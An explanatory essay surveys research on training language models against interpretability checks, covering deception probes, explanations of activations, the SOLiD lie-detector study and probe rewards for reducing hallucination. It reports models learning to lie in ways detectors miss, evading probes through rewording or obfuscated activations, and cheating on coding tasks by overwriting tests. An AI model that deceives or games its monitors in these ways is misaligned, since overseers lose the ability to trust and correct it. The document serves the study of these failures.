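# Training Against Interpretability Checks: Evaded Probes, Persuasive False Explanations and Formal Proofs

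## Probes, explanations and proofs as training targets

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what neural networks do internally. A network turns input into output through many layers of arithmetic, and the numbers it computes along the way are called activations. These numbers result from training rather than human design, and a list of them means nothing to a reader, so researchers build tools that turn them into a classification, an English sentence or a mathematical guarantee.

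Researchers designed most of these tools to inspect models, but some now also use them in training. A model earns reward when a tool detects no problem, or a system that writes explanations earns reward when a tool scores them highly. A tool used this way is a check, meaning any procedure that passes or scores a model's internals or an explanation of them. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, including changes unrelated to what the check's builders wanted to measure.

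### A probe, an explanation and a certificate

A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property, such as deception, from a model's activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest kind, which multiplies the activations at each token (a word or piece of a word) by a fixed list of weights, adds up the products and averages the sums over the text. If the result passes a threshold, the probe flags the text. Suppose each token had only two activations and the weights were 2 and −1. A one-token text with activations of 1.5 and 0.5 would score 2.5, one with activations of 0.2 and 1.0 would score −0.6, and a threshold of 1 would flag only the first. Real models have thousands of activations per token, but the probe needs little extra computation because the model has already produced them. Google DeepMind runs probes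 in its Gemini models to catch misuse.

A probe can rank deceptive cases above honest ones reliably and still miss most of them at a strict threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, tested a probe for falsification that scored a random deceptive case above a random honest one about 98% of the time. The probe caught 56.8% of deceptive cases at a threshold that allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a threshold that allowed them on 1%. A training penalty based on the stricter threshold would miss about four in five deceptive cases from the start of training.

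A natural-language explanation puts the content of activations into words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that writes a short text about an activation from the company's model Claude. Before Claude wrote the line completing a rhymed couplet, the tool's text described a plan to end on "rabbit". In another case, the text wrongly stated that a document contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket".

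The white jacket is a small failure of faithfulness. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn against confusing this with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though the highlights bear no relation to how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness measured by degree, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that a check must be able to refute an explanation, since a test that every explanation passes can't distinguish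 faithful explanations from unfaithful ones.

A certificate is a guarantee, computed by a sound method, that a stated bound holds for every input in a given set. Suppose a network computes only y = max(0, 2x − 1), and x ranges from 0 to 1. Then 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 1. This proof covers infinitely many inputs, which could never all be tested one at a time. The specification is the exact statement proved, here "for every x from 0 to 1, y is at most 1". A checker is sound if, given its stated assumptions, it never accepts a false statement. A sound checker can still accept a loose bound, such as "y is at most 50", and the guarantee does not extend beyond the specification. At x = 1.5, for example, the same network outputs 2. Proofs about the accuracy of real but small language models work the same way, with far more arithmetic.

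### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, made the narrower claim that an observed pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the ways this happens into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In all of them, someone optimizes a proxy and its statistical link to the goal breaks. Goodharting is raising a score in ways that break its link to what it was meant to track.

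Regressional Goodhart requires only noise in the measure. If the measure equals the goal plus a random error, selecting for a high measure selects for both a high goal value and a high error. Suppose a researcher generates a thousand explanations of one activation and keeps the one with the highest score. If quality and error vary equally and both follow the bell curve, a top explanation that scores 4 points above average is, in expectation, only 2 points better than average. That loss is tolerable, but *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the result depends heavily on the error's distribution. If large errors are common enough (a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), the relation reverses among the top scorers, and harder selection yields worse explanations.

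Probes are trained on ordinary activations. In extremal Goodhart, training a model to drive a probe's score to an extreme can push the model's activations into regions not covered by the probe's labelled examples. Probes are fragile outside their training range even without this pressure. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on something that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as its example. Informative answers tend to be both better and longer, so a reward model (a model trained to predict which outputs graders prefer, used to score another model in training) may learn to favour length. Padding then raises the score without improving the answer. In explanations of activations, specific detail could raise the score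 in the same way. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, report that some deception probes also respond to spurious correlations and flag honest answers. A model trained against such a probe could lower the probe's score by dropping the spurious feature while continuing to deceive.

The adversarial form requires a second agent that has its own aims and takes the measure into account when it acts. An interpretability example would be a model that has goals its overseers do not share, knows about their probe, and chooses its behaviour so that the probe does not fire. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set this case aside in 2022 because the models of the time were too weak for it. That assumption is less safe now. Anthropic reports that when Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, explanations of its activations described thinking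 about how to avoid detection. Those explanations are themselves machine-written, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

Manheim and Garrabrant note that the forms often occur together. Only the adversarial form involves intent, so gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, can make a check unreliable even in a model that has no aims.

### Training the model and training the explainer

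Pressure can fall on the model under explanation or on the explainer, the system that describes it, and different things break in each case.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one network to turn an activation into text and another to rebuild the activation from that text, while the model under study stays frozen. The model's activations therefore cannot shift to escape description, but the descriptions may stop being faithful even as their score rises. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a cruder case, in which an explanation generator trained on human-written explanations learns to sound right, with no guarantee of faithfulness. When a language model is trained on explanations of its own answers, the same weights produce both, so the training can change the answers as well as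 the explanations.

Training a model against a fixed check is meant to remove the unwanted behaviour, but the model can also pass the check in two other ways. In evasion through the text, the model keeps the behaviour but rewords its output so that the check does not flag it. With obfuscated activations, the activations still carry the flagged content, but in a form the probe no longer detects. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) found that such activations are widespread. A careful reader may catch evasion through the text, but obfuscated activations may leave no trace in the output. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, consider obfuscated activations the greater worry because other interpretability tools may fail along with the probe.

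### How the score reaches the weights

The essay *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* distinguishes putting a probe's score into the loss (the quantity that training lowers) from putting it into the reward. The probe is a formula applied to activations, so when its score is in the loss, gradients show how to change each weight to lower it. When the score is in the reward, it is only a number attached to a finished output, and reinforcement learning makes outputs with better scores more likely.

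Developers can also use a check to choose or label training data. In *probe based data attribution*, the interpretability company Goodfire ranked pairs of preferred and rejected answers, removed the 30,000 top-ranked pairs or swapped their labels, and then retrained the model. Other researchers have similarly used a lie detector to label the data.

The difference between loss and reward can be made exact. Write θ for the model's weights, p(y; θ) for the probability that the model produces the output y, and r(y, θ) for the reward. The reward depends on θ because the probe reads activations, and the weights determine the activations even when the text is fixed. The expected reward, summed over all possible outputs, is

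J(θ) = Σ p(y; θ) · r(y, θ)

By the product rule,

∇J = Σ r · ∇p + Σ p · ∇r

and since ∇p = p · ∇log p, both sums become averages over outputs that the model samples:

∇J = E[r · ∇log p] + E[∇r]

*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) derives this formula for the general case. The text term, E[r · ∇log p], makes well-rewarded texts more probable and needs only the value of r. The activation term, E[∇r], holds the text fixed and changes how the model represents it. Ordinary policy-gradient training, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, computes the text term and omits the activation term. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes two such algorithms, PPO and GRPO, in which the reward enters through an "advantage", a number for how much better an output did than expected. GRPO calculates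 it by comparing each output with others sampled for the same prompt. Both algorithms multiply by the advantage but do not differentiate through it.

A model with only two possible answers makes the omission easier to see. Let q be the probability that it lies and s the probe's score on the lie. The honest answer earns 0.5 and the lie earns 1 − s. Then

J = q(1 − s) + 0.5(1 − q)

∇J = (0.5 − s)∇q − q∇s

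At s = 0.9 the text term is −0.4∇q, which makes lying rarer. The activation term, −q∇s, lowers the lie's probe score. If s falls below 0.5, the text term changes sign and training starts to reward lying.

Leaving out −q∇s removes the term that directly lowers the probe's score on a given text. The model can still learn to evade the probe by changing what it writes, since that kind of evasion works entirely through the text term. The activations also change, because the same weights determine q and s. A small step of size η along −0.4∇q changes s by about −0.4η(∇s · ∇q), which is zero only if the two gradients are at right angles. If the weight changes that make lying more likely also raise the probe's score, training the model to lie less will lower the score of the remaining lies as a side effect.

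Wong and colleagues observed such drift when they trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems that it could cheat on by overwriting the tests. They subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever a probe fired, but no gradient passed through the probe. To tell the two kinds of evasion apart, they also ran the new outputs through the original model. If the probe failed on the original model's activations too, the text alone was enough to evade it. A difference between the trained and original models' scores on the same text showed that the activations had moved. In every run with a probe penalty, evasion through the text came first, and the activations moved only after cheating had become dominant. The average shift was −0.24 on a probe score that runs from 0 to 1. The two-answer sketch allows for such a shift but does not predict its timing, and results from a model with four billion parameters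 are weak evidence about larger models.

These runs also included a KL penalty, a training cost for moving away from the output probabilities of a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, writes the quantity to maximize as the average of

r − β · KL(model ‖ reference)

where β sets the strength. The penalty is there because a model that maximizes a learned reward alone may exploit the reward's errors. But it compares output probabilities only. A change in activations that leaves the outputs alone costs nothing.

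Changing the training data seems to disturb activations less than training against a probe directly. Dropping a flagged output gives it zero weight in the text term, and no gradient passes through the probe. When Wong and colleagues dropped flagged outputs instead of penalizing them, the shift in activations disappeared, though the model still learned to cheat through outputs that the probe missed. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) reports a similar result: training on pairs of better and worse answers left toxicity detectable by probes, whereas a probe term in the loss did not prevent partial evasion. The paper acknowledges that toxicity is easy to see in the text itself, so the result may not apply to deception.

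### Systems whose reasoning people cannot follow

Suppose a deception probe stops firing halfway through training. If the model gives short factual answers, someone can check them to find out whether the model became honest or the probe stopped working. If it produces long arguments in a field that no available reviewer has mastered, the probe may have been the only evidence of whether the model was honest, and training against the probe has made that evidence unreliable.

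One remedy is to test the trained model with a held-out check, meaning one not used in training. This helps only if the held-out check does not fail along with the training check. In Wong and colleagues' experiments with language models as judges, the judge used in training lost 43% of its accuracy, and three held-out judges lost between 30% and 34%.

Reading the answers more closely is not a reliable substitute for a probe. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) observes that training on human preferences rewards fluent, confident and agreeable answers but does not directly supervise the internal states, so a model could learn to sound sure of an answer that its own computation contradicts. The paper leaves open how often a probe is needed to detect this, since in its tests the model's output probabilities for "yes" and "no" already carried much of the information.

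Human approval of explanations has a more basic limit, which is that it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. A formal check requires less understanding, since a reader can accept the result without following the steps, provided that the checker is sound and the specification is the right one. But the reader must still understand the specification, which in the small example above means noticing that the guarantee stops at x = 1.

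## A lie detector used to label training data

Judging whether a model's answer is honest can require an expert, and paying experts to read every answer in a training set costs too much. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies a cheaper method called SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors). Experts label a small sample of answers as truthful or deceptive, and a probe trained on that sample screens the rest. Experts review the answers that the probe flags, and cheaper reviewers, who can miss a good lie, judge the others. The probe therefore influences the model through the training data, and its score never enters the loss or the reward directly.

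The model still has an incentive to lie. A lie that the probe misses goes to a reviewer who prefers it to the truth, so the highest-scoring model would be one whose lies the probe never catches. Cundy and Gleave wanted to know when training produces such a model rather than an honest one.

### The data and the labels

Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 conversations written by language models. Each one contains background facts for an AI assistant, a user's question and two possible answers, one truthful and one deceptive. In one example, the assistant runs an entertainment app that has recommended age-inappropriate content to children because of a faulty filter. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the incident, and the deceptive one says the system has been working normally. They count an answer as deceptive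 only if the background facts contradict it, so anyone with those facts can check.

The detector is a logistic regression probe that estimates the probability that an answer is a lie. It reads the activations in the middle layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the answer's last token. Cundy and Gleave used 5% of the data to train it and set its threshold. With a lower threshold, the detector catches more lies (a higher true positive rate) but also wrongly flags more truthful answers (a higher false positive rate). It caught most lies while flagging only 0.1% of truthful answers, but catching more than 99% of lies meant flagging over 10% of truthful answers.

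A formula stood in for the reviewers. An undetected lie has a reward of 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1, and the chance that the reviewer picks the lie over the truth is

P(lie chosen) = exp(R_lie) / (exp(R_lie) + exp(R_truth))

This is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%, for an undetected lie and 0.37 / (0.37 + 2.72), or about 12%, for a detected one. Cundy and Gleave report 5% for a detected lie, which looks like a mistake. The formula gives 5% for rewards 3 points apart, but a detected lie is only 2 points below the truth. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Cundy and Gleave co-wrote, reports 12% for the same rewards.

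With 1,000 pairs and a detector that catches 70% of lies, the lie wins about 219 of the 300 pairs where it goes undetected and about 83 of the 700 where it is detected, so the truth wins roughly 70% of the time. The detector is not used after this labelling. A reward model learns to predict the choices, and GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm described earlier, trains the language model to score well with the reward model.

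### When lying pays

Suppose a model lies without knowing which of its lies the detector will catch. If the true positive rate is t, its average reward is

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

The truth gets a reward of 1, and the average reward for a lie falls below that once t exceeds 1/3. At t = 0.7 the average lie gets −0.1. The threshold is similar when counting comparisons instead of rewards, since lies win a share of 0.73 − 0.61t, which falls below half at about t = 0.38.

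Models trained with GRPO nevertheless kept lying, in more than 85% of their answers, until the detector's true positive rate reached about 0.7. Cundy and Gleave put this threshold at different points between 0.6 and 0.75. Training with a detector that catches 60% of lies therefore still produces a model that lies, even though the labels favour the truth by almost two to one.

The calculation goes wrong because t is measured on the lies in the dataset, and the model can tell different ones. If three quarters of the dataset's lies are flat denials, of which the detector catches 90%, and the rest are vague half-truths, of which it catches 10%, its true positive rate is 70%. A model that tells only flat denials then gets an average reward of −0.7, but one that tells only vague half-truths gets 1.7, which is more than it would get for telling the truth. GRPO samples eight answers to each prompt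 and reinforces the better ones, so it can find the second kind of lie. Lying is more rewarding than telling the truth whenever the model finds a kind of lie that the detector misses more than two thirds of the time.

Better detectors make that search harder partly by leaving fewer undetected lies to learn from. The 58,500 pairs used for preference training contain about 17,500 undetected lies at a true positive rate of 70%, but only about 2,900 at 95%. With so few examples, the reward model may never learn what undetected lies have in common. Cundy and Gleave tested this idea with a stronger reward model, trained on the exact rewards instead of on noisy choices between answers. Deception then persisted up to a higher true positive rate, as expected if the original reward model's failure to learn this pattern had been limiting deception.

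They doubt that this fully explains the drop in deception. As the true positive rate rose from 70% to 88%, the share of undetected lies that the stronger reward model recognised fell only modestly, from about 55% to about 35%, yet deception fell from about 90% to about 25%. A break-even point might explain some of this drop, since a small change in what the reward model recognises can determine whether the best available lie scores above or below the truth.

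This arithmetic ignores the KL penalty and assumes that the reward model reproduces the assigned rewards. Real reviewers would not prefer every undetected lie, and they would also care about how useful an answer is, which DolusChat does not measure.

The one-third figure does apply to experts who check answers at random, because an answer's wording doesn't affect its chance of being checked. Cundy and Gleave compared the cost of the two methods. When half of all answers are lies, SOLiD sends so many to the experts that the same number of random checks would also make lying unprofitable. The detector has the advantage when lies are rare. If 10% of 120,000 answers are lies, a detector trained on 300 of them would need about 18,000 expert labels in total. The same number of random checks would catch 15% of lies, and a lie would still earn an average reward of about 1.5. With the detector, the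 average reward would be −0.4, provided that the model does not learn to evade the detector.

### Sampled answers, fixed pairs and the KL penalty

Cundy and Gleave also trained models on the same labels with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO makes the preferred answer in each fixed pair more probable relative to the rejected one, without using a reward model or sampling new answers. These models lied less than 25% of the time when the detector had a realistic true positive rate, and their deception rate rose gradually as the detector got worse.

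This is probably because DPO gives the model little chance to search. The model sees one lie per question, with one verdict, and can't try eight wordings to see which scores best. It still learns how often the reviewers prefer lies in general, which would explain the gradual rise. DPO is safer here because it is worse at maximizing the reward, but Cundy and Gleave note that methods that sample from the model usually give better results in ordinary preference training.

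With GRPO and a detector whose true positive rate was about 70%, honesty depended heavily on the KL penalty. When the penalty's coefficient β was below 0.05, about 90% of the models' answers were undetected lies, and deception fell towards zero as β rose. The strength of the penalty mattered much less when the true positive rate was about 90%.

A rough calculation shows why β has this effect. Switching from the truth to an undetected lie gains 1 point of reward, so it is a net gain as long as β times the KL divergence stays below 1. That allows a divergence of up to 10 at β = 0.1 and up to 1,000 at β = 0.001. With the higher limit, the trained model stopped writing normal prose, and every answer followed one template: a note about responding with caution, then "Initial reports suggest", then a vague phrase about the topic. Such answers are easy to spot. At the default β of 0.1, the answers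 were varied and fluent, which made them much harder to spot.

Relying on a strong penalty may not be practical for the largest models. Cundy and Gleave note that developers of reasoning models have been using lower and lower values of β.

The study also compared the detector's scores for three trained models on the same 100 prompts. A GRPO model trained with a 95% detector lied in 8% of its answers, and its scores resembled those of the dataset's truthful answers. For comparison, the original Llama model lied in about 22% of its answers, partly because some of the prompts describe an assistant that hackers are forcing to lie. A GRPO model trained with a 57% detector lied in 93% of its answers, nearly all of which scored below the threshold used in labelling. Many of them still scored well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but raised more false alarms. This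 fits how the labels worked, since they recorded only whether the detector fired and the model gained nothing by pushing its scores further below the threshold.

The third model, a DPO model trained with an 82% detector, lied in 15% of its answers. Its scores were also raised, but lowering the threshold would have helped less, because most of the answers flagged at the lower threshold would have been true.

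### Evasion through the text alone

Cundy and Gleave run each answer through a frozen copy of the original Llama model, and the detector reads that copy's activations, both when it labels the data and when it evaluates the result. The score therefore depends only on the text. In the notation used earlier, the reward r(y, θ) becomes r(y), and the activation term E[∇r] is exactly zero. Training may still shift the new model's activations as a side effect, but this cannot change the score of a given answer, so the model can evade the detector only by writing different text.

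This also explains why the KL penalty works better here than its limits would suggest. It penalizes the changes in wording that raise the reward, and the changes in activations that it misses don't raise the reward in this setup.

One test question illustrates the rewording. A visitor to a virtual museum asks whether anyone has independently verified a company's environmental record, which the assistant knows to be fabricated. The detector assigned a lie probability above 0.9999 to a flat "yes" and above 0.999 to lies in Russian and in rhyme. A true answer that differed from the flat lie by only a few words scored almost zero, so the detector was responding to more than vocabulary. But a GRPO-trained model's reply that the exhibit drew on public reports and needed no verification scored only 0.0006.

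A reader who knows the facts can recognize that reply as deceptive, but an automated judge may not. Both studies used the language model GPT-4o to decide which answers were deceptive, and Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the judge missed many evasive answers under its original instructions. On 200 answers from a model they had trained with a 70% detector, the judge counted 57.5% as deceptive under the original instructions and 74% under stricter ones. Its verdicts differed on 33 answers, and a human annotator who saw neither verdict called 28 of them deceptive. Cundy and Gleave's deception rates for evasive models may therefore be too low.

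Scoring with a frozen copy does not show whether a probe would still work on the trained model itself. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained new probes on the activations of their trained models, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, and found that the rates of undetected deception changed by no more than the variation between runs. There is therefore no sign that the activations had become harder to read, but the new probes did not recover the missed lies either.

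### Larger models and unfamiliar data

It was unclear whether SOLiD would still work on larger models. Larger models give the detector cleaner activations, but when used as reward models they also learn more from a few undetected lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues ran the procedure on Llama models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and on Alibaba's Qwen3 models from 0.6 billion to 32 billion. They used an algorithm closely related to GRPO and adjusted the KL penalty during training so that every model moved about equally far from its reference model.

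With a detector that caught 99% of lies in the training data, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers at 1 billion parameters to 14% at 405 billion. The downward trend was robust in the Llama models when the detector caught at least 80% of lies, although the largest model had only one run at each setting. As the detector got worse, deception rose less steeply than it had in 2025, probably because the KL control was different and the reward model was trained for less time.

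Part of the improvement has little to do with the detector. Before this training, the smallest models gave deceptive answers about 80% of the time, often because they invented facts, while the largest did so less than 20% of the time. In most conditions, the reference model's deceptiveness predicted the final result about as well as the reward model's preference for undetected lies did. That preference grew with scale when the detector caught 80% of lies or fewer. The result is encouraging for large models under a strong detector, but it does not show that they are worse at exploiting a weak one.

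The method was much less robust to a change of data. The researchers trained the detector on other collections of true and false statements, then lowered its threshold until it caught 90% of DolusChat lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that a detector trained on DolusChat itself wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest Llama answers and 1.9% of honest Qwen answers. Detectors trained on the other collections wrongly flagged between 3.7% and 14% for Llama and between 43% and 67% for Qwen. A similar problem arose when they trained the detector on other models' text and applied it to the model's own writing. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, it flagged more than half of all truthful answers when set to catch a large share of lies.

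Deception hardly rose in the tests with other datasets, because the researchers held the true positive rate fixed and let false alarms increase. A developer with a fixed budget for expert review would instead have to raise the threshold to limit false alarms. That would lower the true positive rate, possibly into the range where Cundy and Gleave's GRPO models became deceptive.

Rejecting every flagged answer without asking an expert avoids the expense. Cundy and Gleave saw signs that this backfires at very high true positive rates, perhaps because rejecting honest answers gives the reward model information about the detector. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not reproduce the problem, even when the detector flagged about half of all honest answers.

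### A probe that may never have measured truth

In these experiments the trained models got past the detector by rewording. *RL-Obfuscation* (Gupta and Jenner, 2025) tested evasion more directly and found that language models rewarded for escaping monitors learned to evade some probes but not others. Even so, a probe's failure on a deceptive model does not necessarily mean that the model has hidden what it knows.

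*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) offers another explanation, which is that the probe may never have measured truth. The experiments use a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to read the bit using only conversations with allies. In these conversations, the true bit and the answer the game prescribes are always the same, so the researcher cannot tell from this data which one the probe has learned. Jayabahu calls this complete overlap perfect aliasing. With a rival, the two are always opposite, so a probe that has learned the prescribed answer will get the truth backwards every time.

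The probe's success is measured as the chance that it scores a random case with bit 1 above a random case with bit 0. Perfect ranking gives 1, guessing gives 0.5 and perfectly reversed ranking gives 0. On rival conversations, the label for truth is the reverse of the label for the prescribed answer, so a probe that achieves *a* as a detector of truth achieves 1 − *a* as a detector of the prescribed answer.

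Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, with reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals every time. The training didn't involve a probe, so it didn't reward the model for evading one. At the final layer, a probe trained only on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals. The probe was almost perfectly wrong, so it detected the prescribed answer with a score of 0.994. If the model had erased the truth, the probe would have scored around 0.5. A second probe, trained on the same model's activations from both kinds of conversation, scored 1.000.

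Aliasing makes this reversal possible but does not guarantee it. Two other models learned to give rivals one fixed answer regardless of the bit, and the ally-only probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for them.

Retraining a probe for each new condition can also mislead. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals, without changing its weights. On rivals, probes retrained for each wording scored from 0.080 to 1.000, while a fixed probe trained on a separate reference wording scored from 0.875 to 1.000. For one wording, both probes scored perfectly on allies, but on the same rival conversations the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986. Someone who saw only the retrained probes' scores might conclude that the wording had changed how the model represents truth.

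The successful probe may be reading a stored copy of the input, because the prompt states the bit outright. It also had about twice as many training examples as the ally-only probe, including labelled lies. When a model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, a probe could still recover it in the later layers, but that model had been instructed to deceive and did so only part of the time. Jayabahu did not rerun the earlier studies in which probes failed, so aliasing is a possible but unestablished explanation of those failures.

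The DolusChat detector avoids this problem because its training data pair a truthful and a deceptive answer to every question, but it may have a related one. Language models wrote nearly all of the deceptive answers on instruction, so being false and being written as a lie go together in the data, and the detector could be responding to either. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that Llama models sometimes gave deceptive answers without being asked to lie. At its working threshold, the detector flagged 9% of these answers from the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% from the 70-billion-parameter model, although it separated instructed lies from the truth almost perfectly. They suggest a different reason for the low rates: the spontaneous lies are subtle, and some disclose the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer does. Under either explanation, a true positive rate of 99% on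 DolusChat is little evidence of how many spontaneous lies the detector would catch.

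## Probes used as rewards to reduce hallucination, and the objection to training on them

In the lie-detector experiments, the probe only labelled the training data. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire put probe scores directly into the reward. Their aim was to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. Hallucinations are hard to train away because someone has to look up every name, date and number in an answer to find the wrong ones. A language model with web search can do this, but it is expensive. The team estimates that scoring 300 steps of training with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have cost at least $344,000 in search fees, whereas the probes did it for about $3,800.

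The trained model and its probes together reduced hallucinations by 58%. Some people in AI safety objected to Goodfire's plans because they believe developers should never train a model on the tools they need to inspect it.

### From a flagged claim to a reward

Prasad and colleagues trained Google's open model Gemma-3-12B-IT on LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 prompts that call for long answers with many checkable facts.

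After Gemma writes an answer, a localization probe reads the activations token by token and marks each claim. A classification probe then estimates the probability that the claim is false. If the estimate is 0.7 or more, Gemma receives a new prompt that presents the answer as a student's work containing a suspect claim. Gemma must choose whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim, then write a short passage that does so. In one example, an answer described the young Grace Kelly staging plays at a family estate called "Kylemore Manor". The correction removed the mention of the estate, which never existed, and instead mentioned Kelly's training at a New York drama academy.

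Two more probes score these passages, one for retractions and one for corrections. A good retraction only has to identify the error, but a good correction must also replace it with something true. Both probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the passage. Gemma writes 32 passages for each flagged claim, and reinforcement learning makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

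Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the labels for all four probes. Using web search, it checked about 5 million claims in 77,000 of Gemma's answers and found 23% of the claims false. It then graded Gemma's attempts to retract or correct the false claims. Before training, 69% of Gemma's retractions succeeded, but only 15% of its corrections did. The two reward probes learned to predict these grades.

Let p be the probability of success that the relevant probe assigns to a passage. The rewards are then

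correction: R = p

retraction: R = 0.65 · (p − λ)

with p and p − λ kept between 0.1 and 0.95. The number λ starts at 0 and rises whenever retractions make up more than 40% of the valid passages. At λ = 0, a retraction with p = 0.9 earns 0.585, so a correction pays better only if its own p is above 0.585. The model therefore does best by correcting what it knows and retracting what it doesn't.

The adjustment was needed because retracting a false claim is easier than fixing one. After 60 steps, the model properly retracted about half of the false claims that the probes had caught and fixed fewer than 3% of them. By step 360, it retracted 36% and fixed 17%.

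The frozen Gemma also judges whether each passage is readable and specific, and these judgments in effect multiply the probe's score. A vague passage gets a reward of 0 and an unreadable one gets −0.2, regardless of p.

### What each safeguard covers

As in the lie-detector experiments, scoring with a frozen copy leaves evasion through the text as the only kind that pays.

The legibility score blocks the crudest version of that, in which a model finds nonsense strings that happen to score well on the probe. It does not check facts, so a fluent, specific and false correction passes, and only the probe can keep it from being rewarded.

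Prasad and colleagues also rely on the probes being simple. A large reward model can fit a limited set of labels in many ways, some of them easy to exploit, whereas a small probe that reads the language model's existing features has fewer ways to fit them. However, the probes are only relatively simple, since the correction probe has 32 attention heads and was trained on 489,000 graded passages, and the localization probe is a small four-layer transformer.

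The KL penalty probably contributed little. Its coefficient was only 0.02, and the team replaced the reference model with the current one partway through training, which let the model drift further from the original.

Asking Gemma to grade its own passages in writing worked much less well than using the probes. The team drew 256 passages per claim from the untrained model and picked one. Passages picked by the probes' scores dealt properly with 34% of the false claims caught, compared with 22% for those picked by Gemma's written scores out of ten. In an earlier version of the project, a model trained on Gemma's written verdicts hallucinated more than before. Gemma's activations evidently contained a better ranking of the passages than its written grades did, which is the main reason to use probes as rewards.

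### Where the 58% comes from

Gemma made about 17.5 false claims per answer before training and 15.8 after training when nothing was inserted into its answers. When the system inserted each retraction or correction as Gemma wrote, the number fell to 9.6, because later text built on fewer errors. The insertions also fixed some of the remaining false claims, leaving about 7.4, or 42% of the original number.

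| Percentage points of reduction | Monitoring, no training | Trained, passages not inserted | Trained, passages inserted, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer false claims from the trained policy | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Effect of corrections placed in context | 26 | 0 | 35 |
| False claims fixed or retracted directly | 5 | 21 | 13 |
| Total | 31 | 31 | 58 |

More than half of the headline reduction in hallucinations can be achieved without training on a probe. When the same monitoring probes interrupted the untrained model and made it reconsider its claims, the reduction was 31%. Training raised this to 57%, and choosing the best of 32 passages added about one more percentage point.

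The 10-point gain from the policy is the most interesting result for anyone who wants a better model rather than a better monitoring system. Training rewarded only the passages about flagged claims, yet the model also made fewer false claims in its ordinary answers. The gain is modest, however, and the test questions came from the same collection as the training questions.

In the complete system, the monitoring probes miss 44% of the false claims, and the model mishandles 42% of those they catch. About 3% of answers become incoherent. When asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real court case, the model first corrected a detail and later wrote that it knew of no such case. It spent the rest of the answer discussing the case and retracting what it had just written.

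### Side effects and a shared grader

A model could reduce its false claims just by making fewer claims overall. Prasad and colleagues checked for this and found 63.4 claims per answer after training, compared with 63.6 before. With passages inserted, the number fell to 59.1, but this explains little of the improvement, because the share of claims that were false also fell, from 28% to 16%. In a blind comparison, Gemini chose the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time. Scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks changed by at most one point, while the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

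The team also tested whether the probes still worked on the trained model's own activations. The two monitoring probes caught 62% of the original Gemma's false claims and 61% of the trained model's. Training did not directly reward changes in these probes' scores, so the result suggests that the model still represented truth in roughly the same way. To test the reward probes, the team used them to pick the best of 32 passages, once with the frozen copy's activations and once with the trained model's. The success rates were 55.5% and 55.3%. This similarity is limited evidence that the reward probes still worked, because a single passage from the trained model already succeeded 52% of the time, so a probe that had stopped working would have lowered the success rate by only about three points.

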